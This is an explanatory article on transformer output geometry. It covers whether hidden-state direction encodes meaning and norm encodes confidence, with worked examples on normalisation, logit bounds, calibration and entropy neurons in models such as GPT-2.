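# Whether vector direction and norm in language model output spaces encode meaning and confidence

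## From hidden vector to next-token probabilities

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token can be a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. Nearly all current models are transformers, neural networks that pass the text through a stack of layers and keep a vector for each token. Each vector is a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and has a direction and a length, called its norm. After the last layer, the model compares one of these vectors with a stored vector for every token it can produce, and uses the results to compute the probabilities.

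People often interpret that last step to mean that the vector's direction encodes meaning and its norm encodes confidence. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which vector they measure and what they mean by confidence.

### The steps of the computation

A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens. "The capital of Australia is" might become five tokens, which occupy five positions. The model looks up a starting vector, the embedding, for each token, and each layer then adds to the vector at every position. The running total is the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Both take their input from the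 stream and add their output to it, so information stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one position after one layer. A model with 36 layers has 37 hidden states per token, counting the embedding, so any study has to choose which to use. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) lists two common choices across positions. One is to use the state at the last token, which draws on all the text before it, and the other is to average the states over the tokens of the response. The output step uses only the hidden state at the last position after the last layer.

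GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use because it is easy to analyze, has 12 layers, 768 numbers per hidden state and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, 4,096 numbers per hidden state and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, according to *VASAE* (2026), which studies both models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 36 layers, 2,880 numbers per hidden state and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models.

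What happens after the last layer is short. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, set it out for models that use LayerNorm. The final normalisation rescales the last hidden state $x$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{x-m(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\epsilon}}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

Here $m(x)$ is the average of the vector's coordinates, $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is their variance, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ scale and shift each coordinate. Many newer models, including gpt-oss, use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the coordinates without subtracting the average.

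The unembedding matrix comes next. It has one row per token, and the dot product of a row with the normalised state is that token's logit, or raw score. For gpt-oss-120b this means 201,088 dot products over 2,880 numbers each, and the matrix alone holds about 579 million parameters. Softmax then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

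The program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again.

Some models have more than one residual stream. DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek, 2026) has several parallel streams, with learned weights that mix them between layers. Each layer still receives an input of the ordinary size, but the hidden state between layers is a small matrix rather than a vector. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability tools are built for a single stream and do not transfer directly.

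### Direction, norm and angle in two dimensions

If we leave out the normalisation for now, a hidden state with only two coordinates, $h=(3,4)$, has norm $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. Dividing $h$ by its norm gives its direction, $(0.6,\,0.8)$, a vector of length 1.

Suppose the hidden vector is $(3,4)$ and the vocabulary has two tokens, "cat" with the row $(2,1)$ and "dog" with the row $(1,2)$. The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, so "cat" gets $3\cdot2+4\cdot1=10$ and "dog" gets $3\cdot1+4\cdot2=11$. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities of 27% for "cat" and 73% for "dog". Dividing a dot product by both norms gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The cosines are 0.89 for "cat" and 0.98 for "dog". The two rows have equal norms, so "dog"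 scores higher only because its row is closer in direction to the hidden vector.

Doubling the hidden state to $(6,8)$ leaves the cosines unchanged but doubles the logits to 20 and 22. "Dog" is still the most likely token, and its probability rises to 88%. This is the algebra behind "norm is confidence", and it is correct if the dot products use the hidden state directly. But a real model applies the final normalisation first, and RMSNorm turns $(3,4)$ and $(6,8)$ into the same vector, roughly $(0.85,\,1.13)$ before the learned scaling.

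### The claim and its origin in word vectors

The strong form of the claim is that a hidden state's direction encodes its meaning and its norm encodes the model's confidence. If so, two hidden states that point the same way have the same meaning, and the longer one corresponds to a more certain prediction.

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, come close to stating it. They describe a view on which direction encodes the semantic side of a representation while magnitude loosely encodes "intensity", "uncertainty" or "strength of representation". They also had an early objection. In a purely linear network, scaling one layer would only scale the output. Real networks contain units that switch on or off at a threshold, so scaling one layer can change the direction of the vectors in later layers, and with it the content. When they scaled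 up the hidden activations that a picture of a cougar produced in an image classifier, the network labelled it a cheetah. (That is still a big cat, which they count in favour of the view.)

Both parts of the claim, about direction and about length, go back to work on word vectors that came before transformers. Word2vec, a small network from 2013, learns one fixed vector per word by predicting words from their neighbours. The more famous results were about direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) cites the finding that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", gives the vector for "queen". Researchers mostly discarded length, because vectors scaled to length 1 did better on similarity tasks.

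Schakel and Wilson (2015), in *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, argued that the length of a word's vector was worth keeping. They trained word2vec on the titles and abstracts of about 29,000 physics papers. "June" occurs 73 times, nearly always in the date of a school or conference, and its vector has length 5.95. "May" occurs 2,229 times, mostly as an auxiliary verb in varied contexts, and has length 2.23. "The" occurs over 250,000 times and has length 1.49. Their explanation is that each context moves a word's vector in a different direction during training, so a word with many unrelated contexts ends up with a short average vector. Length also depends on frequency, and among rare words, those that occur more often have longer vectors.

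In that corpus, word frequency and variety of context varied together. Wilson and Schakel (2015) separated them in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* by editing training text from Wikipedia. They replaced a word such as "cat" with a family of invented words that shared its contexts but occurred at different rates, and in another experiment they scattered invented words into random contexts. Vector length grew roughly linearly with frequency when contexts were fixed, and shrank as contexts got noisier when frequency was fixed. Direction also drifted with frequency even when the contexts stayed the same, so even in word2vec, direction did not reflect meaning alone.

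None of this concerns confidence in a prediction. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira, 2022) provides the closest link. It shows that a word vector's squared norm tracks how much the distribution of words appearing near that word differs from the corpus's overall word frequencies. The difference is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A straight line fitted to the more common words had an $R^2$ of 0.83. The output layer of a language model has the same mathematical form, so the paper extends the argument to hidden states, after centring them and reweighting their coordinates. The relation held approximately for RoBERTa and Llama 2, but less closely than for word2vec.

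But departure from the average doesn't measure certainty alone, because it also depends on how common the predicted word is. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of a corpus and another word occurs once in a million words. A prediction that puts all its probability on "the" has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/0.05)\approx3.0$ from the word frequencies, while one that puts all its probability on the rarer word has a divergence of 13.8, even though both predictions are completely certain.

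### Four vectors whose norm people measure

"The norm" can belong to any of these:

| Vector | How many | What sets its norm |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-layer hidden state | One per position and layer | The embedding plus whatever the layers so far have added |
| Last hidden state before the final normalisation | One per position | The embedding plus the output of every layer |
| Last hidden state after the final normalisation | One per position | Mostly the normalisation and its learned stretching |
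| Row of the unembedding matrix | One per token in the vocabulary | Training; it is the same for every text |

A claim about one kind of vector need not hold for another. The word2vec results apply most directly to the rows of the unembedding matrix, because these are also fixed vectors, one per vocabulary item. They provide little evidence about a hidden state, which the model computes anew for every text.

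The mid-layer state is the least straightforward. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Sai Teja, 2026) reports norms of about 15 to 25 in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, a small research model. In most designs each later layer normalises its own input, so doubling a mid-layer state does not double what the later layers add. The doubled state then makes up more of the final sum, which changes the final direction. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and unembedding matrix to a mid-layer state, and in doing so removes nearly all of that state's norm.

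How much norms vary also depends on the model. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found fairly uniform norms in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models and a much wider spread in Gemma. In every model, the spread was smallest after the last block. They caution that variation in the norm does not by itself show whether a concept is encoded in the norm or in the direction.

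Software libraries offer a "last hidden state", but some models normalise it before returning it and others don't, according to a reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs*. A plot of its norm against confidence may therefore show little more than the effect of normalisation.

### Three kinds of confidence

Token confidence is how concentrated the next-token distribution is, whether or not the top token is right. Answer confidence is an estimate of the probability that the model's answer is correct. Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.

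Token confidence, answer confidence and stated confidence can all disagree. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, use the example of a model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, and note that models produce misconceptions as fluently as facts. Suppose the model puts 90% on the token "Sydney", so its token confidence is 0.9. If it has been right 30% of the time on similar questions that people often get wrong, a reasonable answer confidence is 0.3. If it writes "about 70%" when a user asks how sure it is, its stated confidence is 0.7.

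Token confidence can also be low when the answer is hardly in doubt. For example, a model might split its probability between "Canberra", "The" and "It" as the opening token, even though every continuation goes on to name Canberra. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) addresses this by defining the probability of a meaning as the sum over all the token sequences that express it. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) makes the more general point that a model assigns probabilities to token sequences, not states of the world, so researchers have to supply the map between them. On stated confidence, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites work from 2022 in which models' judgments of their own outputs were partly calibrated.

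### Entropy and calibration

The usual measure of token confidence is entropy, $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, in bits. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely (15.6 bits for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens). Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't measure whether a prediction is true. In the cat-and-dog example, doubling the hidden state cut the entropy from 0.84 to 0.53 bits.

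A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Suppose a model answers five questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets four right, an accuracy of 0.8. It answers five more with a confidence of 0.6 and gets two right, an accuracy of 0.4. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the share of answers in each group: $0.5\cdot0.1+0.5\cdot0.2=0.15$.

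A low ECE isn't enough to make a score useful. If the model had given all ten answers a score of 0.6, its ECE would be zero because six of them are right, but you couldn't tell from the scores which six. Researchers use AUROC to measure how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant 0.6 has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random guessing, while the model's actual scores have a worse ECE but an AUROC of 0.71.

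### What a probe can show

Much of the evidence about hidden states comes from probes. A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from the hidden state alone. In the simplest case, it finds one direction, and the state's position along that direction determines the prediction. If the probe works on new examples, the hidden state contains information about the property. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) notes that this "does not by itself prove" that the model uses the direction causally. A linear probe's failure also doesn't prove that the information is absent, since the state may hold it in a form that no single direction captures.

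To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change the hidden state and see how the output changes. Peng and colleagues did this in a model with four parallel residual streams. Two of the streams held fairly similar representations but were not interchangeable. When they set both to zero and then restored one at a time, restoring one undid an average of 82% of the change in the output distribution, and restoring the other undid 67%.

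## What direction and norm do in the output formula

### The logit as a product

Rearranging the formula for the cosine gives a token's logit as the norm of its unembedding row $w_t$ times the norm of the hidden vector $h$ times the cosine of the angle between them, plus a bias $b_t$ if the model has one:

$$z_t=\|w_t\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_t+b_t$$

*Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) uses this form to work out which words a model can predict. The row norm and the bias depend only on the token, while the angle depends on both the token and the text. The hidden norm is the only factor all tokens share, so it looks like a natural place to store confidence.

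Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with the rows A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (−1, 0, 0), and no biases. The hidden vector (0.8, 0.6, 0) has norm 1. Its cosines with the three rows are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.8, and these are also the logits because every norm is 1. Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.49, 0.41 and 0.10. All three rows have a zero in the third coordinate, so the hidden vector's third coordinate does not affect any dot product.

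### Norm as inverse temperature

Doubling the hidden vector to (1.6, 1.2, 0) doubles every logit, as in the cat-and-dog example. A's probability rises to 0.58, B's becomes 0.39, and C's falls to 0.02, but their order stays the same.

Multiplying all logits by one positive number $\beta$ is the same operation as changing the temperature setting of a chatbot, and $\beta$ is the inverse of the temperature. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove what it does to a single prediction. The ranking cannot change, because multiplying by a positive number keeps larger logits larger. The entropy $H$, here in natural-log units, changes at the rate

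$$\frac{dH}{d\beta}=-\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

where the variance weights each logit by its token's current probability. A variance is never negative, so a larger $\beta$ can only lower the entropy, and it leaves the entropy alone only if all the logits are equal. The top probability rises as well. As $\beta$ approaches zero the distribution becomes uniform, and as it grows without limit all the probability goes to the top token (if there is no tie). In the example, doubling the norm cuts the entropy from 1.36 to 1.11 bits.

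They also prove a kind of converse. If a linear operation on the logits never changes which token comes first, it can only multiply them all by a positive number and add a shared amount to each. Adding the shared amount doesn't change the softmax output, so rescaling is the only linear way to adjust confidence that is guaranteed to keep the same top token.

The hidden vector's direction determines the ranking of tokens by itself only if the biases are zero, or at least equal. Suppose B has a bias of 0.3. At norm 1 the logits of A and B are 0.8 and 0.9, so B ranks first. At norm 2 they are 1.6 and 1.5, so A ranks first. The hidden norm multiplies the dot product but not the bias, so the biases affect the ranking more when the hidden vector is short. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, point out more generally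 that with a bias term, some rankings are reachable only if the hidden vector is long enough.

Even where the algebra holds, a single shared factor probably doesn't explain most of the difference between a confident prediction and an unconfident one. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, sorted the logits of ten small models from largest to smallest. The top 2,000 fall almost on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rank. Multiplying every logit by $\beta$ makes that line $\beta$ times steeper, so if predictions differed only in temperature, a steeper line would always go with lower entropy. The correlation they found between steepness and entropy was −0.33. The correlation must be weak partly because the fit weights all 2,000 logits equally, while entropy depends mostly on the largest few. Still, the result suggests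 that contexts differ in the shape of their logits as well as in the scale.

### How row norms and biases favour some tokens

The other norm in the formula is that of the token's row. If B's row were (0, 1.5, 0), its logit for the original hidden vector would be 0.9, higher than A's, even though the hidden vector would still be closer in angle to A. In general, Demeter and colleagues show that a token can have a higher logit than another that is closer in angle if the ratio of their row norms exceeds the inverse ratio of their cosines. Here the ratio of norms is 1.5, and the inverse ratio of cosines is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33.

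They describe a longer row as an advantage at equal angles, but this is true only below 90 degrees. C has a negative cosine, so doubling its row's length would lower its logit from −0.8 to −1.6. A long row makes a token's logit more sensitive to the hidden vector in both directions. A bias instead raises or lowers a token's logit by the same amount in every context.

Even without normalisation, the hidden vector's direction determines which token scores highest only for a given set of row norms. The token with the highest cosine can have a lower logit than another token, so it is only approximately right to say that direction determines the token.

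### Tokens that can never rank first

Some arrangements of rows make it impossible for a token to win at all. Add a fourth token, D = (0, 0.5, 0). This row is a weighted average of the others: half of B, a quarter of A and a quarter of C. The dot product respects averages, so for any hidden vector whatever,

$$z_D=\tfrac12 z_B+\tfrac14 z_A+\tfrac14 z_C$$

D's logit is an average of other logits, so it can never be the highest alone. Even when the hidden vector points straight at D, B has a higher logit because it lies in the same direction and has twice the norm. D's probability peaks at about 26%, when the hidden vector points only slightly towards D.

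The general condition is that a token's row lies inside the convex hull of the other rows, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Demeter and colleagues call the consequence stolen probability. They looked for it in two kinds of trained recurrent network, an architecture that came before transformers, with 50 to 200 numbers per hidden vector. They used an approximate test to sort the vocabulary into interior and non-interior words, then recorded the highest probability each word received on the training text. In the weakest model, the 500 interior words with the highest peaks averaged 0.004%, compared with 44.3% for the non-interior group. A trigram model, which only counts three-word sequences, reached 20.7% for the interior words, so some of them were predictable from the text.

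Short rows are more likely to lie inside the hull, but shortness doesn't fully explain why interior words have lower peaks. Among words in one model with row norms in the same range, interior words still had lower peaks, averaging 1.4% compared with 4.1% for the other words.

The effect fades as vectors gain dimensions. In the stronger of the two networks, the peak probability of interior words averaged 0.4% with 50 dimensions and 40% with 200. Current models have thousands of dimensions, and a point is much less likely to be surrounded in so many. Grivas and colleagues built an exact test that also handles bias terms and ran it on 150 public models. In 13 of the 143 translation models, they found tokens that could never rank first, mostly single characters and rare fragments. They found none in the 7 language models. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same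 code to two more transformer language models and also found none.

Stolen probability is therefore more a theoretical limit than a practical problem for today's models, but a milder version applies to all of them. Because their hidden vectors have fewer dimensions than there are tokens, the models cannot produce every possible ranking of those tokens. Grivas and colleagues give the example of four tokens in two dimensions, where only 12 of the 24 orderings are reachable.

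### What softmax discards

Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit multiplies every exponential by $e^c$. That factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of softmax, and cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}}=\frac{e^c e^{z_i}}{e^c\sum_j e^{z_j}}=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The logits (0.8, 0.6, −0.8) and (100.8, 100.6, 99.2) therefore give the same probabilities, so a large logit alone is not evidence of confidence. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) tracks how logits grow during training and accordingly reports their size both with and without the part shared by all of them.

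Only differences between logits count. Without biases, the log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is

$$\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}=(w_A-w_B)\cdot h$$

so what matters for the choice between A and B is how the hidden vector lines up with the difference between their rows. If all the rows in a vocabulary have some component in common, the hidden vector can move along it, and shift every logit a long way, without any effect on the output.

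### Normalisation cancels the norm

The analysis so far applies to $h$, the vector that enters the dot product, but not directly to $x$, the raw hidden state before the final normalisation.

Multiplying $x$ by a positive constant $c$ does not change the output of RMSNorm. RMSNorm divides $x$ by the root mean square of its $d$ coordinates, and both are multiplied by $c$, so the factor cancels. The same is true of LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the coordinates and divides the remainder by their standard deviation, because all three quantities are multiplied by $c$. The learned gain and bias are applied after the division and do not depend on $c$. LayerNorm also removes any constant added to every coordinate of $x$, since this changes only the average, which LayerNorm subtracts.

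The small constant $\epsilon$ makes this slightly inexact. For RMSNorm without the gain,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(cx)=\frac{cx}{\sqrt{c^2\,\overline{x^2}+\epsilon}}=\frac{x}{\sqrt{\overline{x^2}+\epsilon/c^2}}$$

where $\overline{x^2}$ is the mean of the squared coordinates. Rescaling the hidden state by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\epsilon$ by $c^2$. With a typical $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, that only matters if the coordinates are themselves around 0.003 in size. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, measured how far normalised states fall short of their full length in two models, one with 64 dimensions and one with 4,096. Both sets of norms clustered near the maximum, and more tightly in the larger model.

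In three dimensions, RMSNorm produces vectors of norm $\sqrt3$. If the example model has a learned gain of 5.77 on every coordinate, the norm becomes 10. The hidden states (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (1.6, 1.2, 0) then both become (8, 6, 0) and give probabilities of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.00. Doubling the raw hidden state changes A's probability by about two parts in a million, and only because of $\epsilon$.

It is possible to write the whole output step without the hidden norm. Every part of the normalisation except the division is linear, so it can move into the unembedding rows without changing any logit. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) calls the result a token's effective readout vector, $u_t$. For RMSNorm it is the row multiplied coordinate by coordinate with the gain. Leaving out $\epsilon$ and any output bias, the logit becomes

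$$z_t=\sqrt d\,\|u_t\|\cos\theta_t$$

where $\theta_t$ is the angle between the raw hidden state and $u_t$. LayerNorm gives the same formula for the hidden state after mean subtraction, plus a fixed amount per token that comes from its learned bias. The first formula had $\|h\|$ where this one has $\sqrt d$, which is the same for every text. The gain and the row norms still set an overall temperature (without the gain of 5.77, A's probability would be 0.57 instead of 0.88), but training fixes that temperature once for all contexts.

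Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that the division itself can't move into the weights. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a constant in place of the changing divisor. In these models the norm of the last hidden state is an inverse temperature again. On ordinary web text, the largest model, GPT-2 XL, had a loss (the average of $-\ln p$ for the token that actually came next) only 0.03 higher than with LayerNorm. On a broader collection that contained tokens missing from the fine-tuning data, the median loss was 1.09 but the mean was 130. They attribute the high mean to extreme overconfidence on a few sequences. The modified network doesn't limit the norm of the hidden state, so the logits are unlimited too.

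### Less confidence from a longer vector

Since rescaling has no effect, a normalised model can change its confidence only by changing the direction of the last hidden state. It can turn the state towards one token's row and away from the others, or change how far the state points along the coordinate where every row has a zero entry.

Setting the third coordinate of the original hidden vector to 1.73 doubles the vector's norm from 1 to 2 but leaves the dot products with it unchanged. To reach the same final length, RMSNorm now multiplies the vector by 5 instead of 10, which gives (4, 3, 8.66) instead of (8, 6, 0). The logits halve to 4, 3 and −4, and A's probability drops to 0.73.

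| Raw hidden state | Raw norm | A / B / C without normalisation | A / B / C after normalisation to norm 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1 | 0.49 / 0.41 / 0.10 | 0.88 / 0.12 / 0.00 |
| (1.6, 1.2, 0) | 2 | 0.58 / 0.39 / 0.02 | 0.88 / 0.12 / 0.00 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 1.73) | 2 | 0.49 / 0.41 / 0.10 | 0.73 / 0.27 / 0.00 |

In the last row of the table, the raw norm has doubled but confidence has fallen, which is the opposite of what we would expect if norm were confidence. The hidden state has rotated 60 degrees out of the plane that contains the token rows, which halves its cosine with each of them. This lowers confidence without changing the ranking, exactly as raising the temperature would.

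A longer raw vector can also mean more confidence. If the extra 1.73 goes along A's row instead, the raw norm rises to 2.60 and A's probability rises to 0.999. The arithmetic alone therefore doesn't determine whether confidence rises or falls with raw norm. That depends on the direction of the added length, which depends on the particular trained model.

Trained models have directions that work like the third coordinate. Stolfo and colleagues found that the unembedding matrix of GPT-2 small barely responds to about a dozen of its 768 directions, and that some neurons in the last layer write almost exclusively into those dozen.

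However, a direction with only small weights in the matrix can still change which token ranks first when the logits are close and the hidden state has a large component along that direction. Suppose the third entries in the rows of A and B were −0.1 and 0.1 instead of zero. For the normalised vector (4, 3, 8.66), A's logit would fall to 3.13 and B's would rise to 3.87, so B would rank first.

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) shows that this happens in practice. In ten models with up to 8 billion parameters, Xu sorted the directions of the last hidden state by how far a step along each one moves the logits, and took the weakest 5%. Replacing a state's component in those directions with its average value moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the predicted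 probabilities several times as much. This is because the few plausible tokens in a context, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the", tend to differ along directions in which the vocabulary as a whole hardly varies.

The results varied widely between documents. The total effect on the prediction was larger than for random changes in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and a small share of documents accounted for most of the extra loss. Xu's main comparison also held the normalisation's divisor fixed to isolate the direct route from hidden state to logits, but the excess remained when Xu let the divisor change as it does in the real model. So a component in the weakly read directions can affect the output through the norm, which scales all the logits together and changes only confidence, and also directly, which can reorder the leading candidates.

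### Why the logits lie on an ellipsoid

Before the gain is applied, normalised states all have length $\sqrt d$, so they lie on a sphere. The gain stretches this sphere along the coordinate axes, and the unembedding matrix then stretches and rotates it into the much larger space of logits. Both steps are linear, so the sphere becomes an ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that every logit vector a model can produce lies on one ellipsoid, which the weights of the last steps determine. LayerNorm's mean subtraction reduces the ellipsoid's dimension by one, and its learned bias moves the ellipsoid away from the origin.

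In the example, the logits always have the form $(a, b, -a)$ with $a^2+b^2\le100$. This ellipsoid is flattened into a filled ellipse because the third coordinate contributes nothing to the logits. The confident prediction (8, 6, −8) is on its edge. The hedged prediction (4, 3, −4) is halfway between that point and the centre, where all logits are equal and the distribution is uniform. In real unembedding matrices, no direction has exactly zero effect on the logits, so their ellipsoids are very thin in some directions instead of flat.

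Finlayson and colleagues tested whether the ellipsoid is precise enough to identify a model. They took outputs from Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss and measured each output's distance from each model's ellipsoid. Each output was always closest to the ellipsoid of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude. The method even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint just before it. This is good evidence that the fixed length is a real constraint in working models and that $\epsilon$ has little effect on it.

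The logits are bounded because the ellipsoid is finite. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that the output of RMSNorm can't be longer than $\sqrt d$ times the largest gain. Ignoring any bias, a token's logit therefore can't exceed this maximum length times the token's row norm. In the example, A's probability always falls short of 1 by at least about one in a million, whereas a model without normalisation could make that gap arbitrarily small by lengthening the vector.

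### Soft caps on the logits

Some models put a further limit on the logits after the unembedding. *Gemma 2* (2024), the report on a family of open-weight models from Google, gives the formula

$$\tilde z=30\,\tanh(z/30)$$

which leaves small logits almost unchanged and squeezes large ones so that they stay between −30 and 30. The Gemma documentation's *Gemma3 4B* page lists no such cap for the next generation, but a Gemma 4 configuration file on Hugging Face has it back at 30. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model for mathematical reasoning, uses a shifted sigmoid that keeps logits between 0 and 23, with the aim of making training more stable.

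Both functions always increase, so they preserve the ranking. Scale invariance still holds because the cap comes after the normalisation. But a constant added to every logit before the cap no longer cancels in the softmax. With Gemma 2's cap, the logits 8, 6 and −8 give A a probability of 0.87, close to the uncapped 0.88. Adding 30 to all three before the cap lowers A's probability to 0.64, because the curve is flatter there and the gap between A and B shrinks. In a capped model, a component that all token rows share can therefore lower confidence directly.

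The cap also makes the output step less linear, which matters for predicting the effect of edits to hidden states. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) used an angle and a linear approximation to predict the largest effect such an edit could have. The typical error was 2.1% to 5.6% for models without a cap and 28% for Gemma 2, which has one. Removing Gemma 2's cap while keeping the same hidden states eliminated most of the difference, but not all of it.

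## How models set confidence through the final normalisation

Several trained models lower their confidence by lengthening the raw hidden state in directions that the unembedding matrix maps close to zero. Part of this lengthening comes from a few neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons.

### How an entropy neuron works

The feed-forward block in each layer consists of neurons (3,072 in GPT-2 small). Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the hidden state. It multiplies a fixed output vector, learned in training, by this activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix come after the last layer, so a neuron in that layer can affect the output in two ways. It can change the logits directly, if its output vector points towards some tokens' rows of the unembedding matrix and away from others, or it can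 change the number that the normalisation divides by.

An entropy neuron acts mostly by changing the divisor in the final normalisation. Its output vector lies in the effective null space, the directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. When the neuron fires, the hidden state gets longer, the divisor grows, and all the logits shrink by the same factor, as they did in the three-token example when the third coordinate grew.

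Suppose the part of the hidden state that the matrix does read has norm $r$, and the part in the null space has norm $n$. Compared with a state that has no null-space part, the logits shrink by the factor

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+n^2}}$$

If $n$ is a tenth of $r$, the logits shrink by only 0.5%, and if $n$ equals $r$, they shrink by 29%. A neuron acting alone therefore has to write a large vector to have much effect. Its output has a larger effect if other components have already written in the same direction. For example, raising $n$ from $0.5r$ to $0.6r$ shrinks the logits by another 4%. If the state already has a component in the opposite direction, the neuron's output first cancels that component, which shortens the state and raises confidence.

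### How researchers found these neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) named entropy neurons in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They were looking at neurons with a high weight norm, because training penalises large weights and a neuron that keeps them is probably useful. Most of these neurons were uninteresting and responded mainly to the start of a text. But the neuron with the 15th largest norm in a GPT-2 medium model, number 945 in the last layer, had the least varied effects on the logits of any neuron in the model. A neuron in the last layer can only affect the output, yet this one seemed to have almost no effect there despite its large weights.

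The standard measure of this second property is LogitVar. For a neuron with output vector $w_{\text{out}}$, it is the variance, over all tokens $t$ in the vocabulary, of the cosine between that vector and the token's row:

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w_{\text{out}})=\mathrm{Var}_t\left(\frac{w_t\cdot w_{\text{out}}}{\|w_t\|\,\|w_{\text{out}}\|}\right)$$

LogitVar is low if the cosines are all near zero or all about equal. In the second case, if the rows have similar norms, the neuron adds roughly the same amount to every logit, and softmax cancels it. Researchers usually detect entropy neurons by looking for a high weight norm together with low LogitVar.

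Gurnee and colleagues tested the effect of neuron 945 by fixing its activation at a series of values, and did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. As neuron 945's activation rose, LayerNorm's divisor and the entropy also rose, while the rank of the true next token stayed mostly the same. The loss rose or fell depending on whether the model had initially been overconfident or underconfident.

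They also found a neuron one layer earlier whose output vector points in almost the opposite direction (cosine −0.886). Raising its activation lowered both the divisor and the entropy. They suggest that the model may have one or more general uncertainty directions, along which different neurons push in opposite ways.

Gurnee and colleagues caution that forcing a neuron to a chosen value shows what it can do, but the model may not use it that way on ordinary text. They also saw cases in which raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy. The cancellation described above, where the hidden state already points the other way, may explain these cases, but they didn't establish the cause.

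### Freezing the LayerNorm scale

Stolfo and colleagues tested whether a neuron acts through LayerNorm's divisor. They replaced the neuron's activation with its average over a dataset (mean ablation) and measured the absolute change in loss, which is the neuron's total effect. Then they repeated the ablation with the divisor frozen at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect on the logits. One minus the ratio of direct to total effect gives the share that comes from changing the divisor.

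They ran the test on 25,600 tokens of web text in GPT-2 small. Freezing the divisor made a substantial difference for the six entropy neurons but no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For some of the entropy neurons, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total effect.

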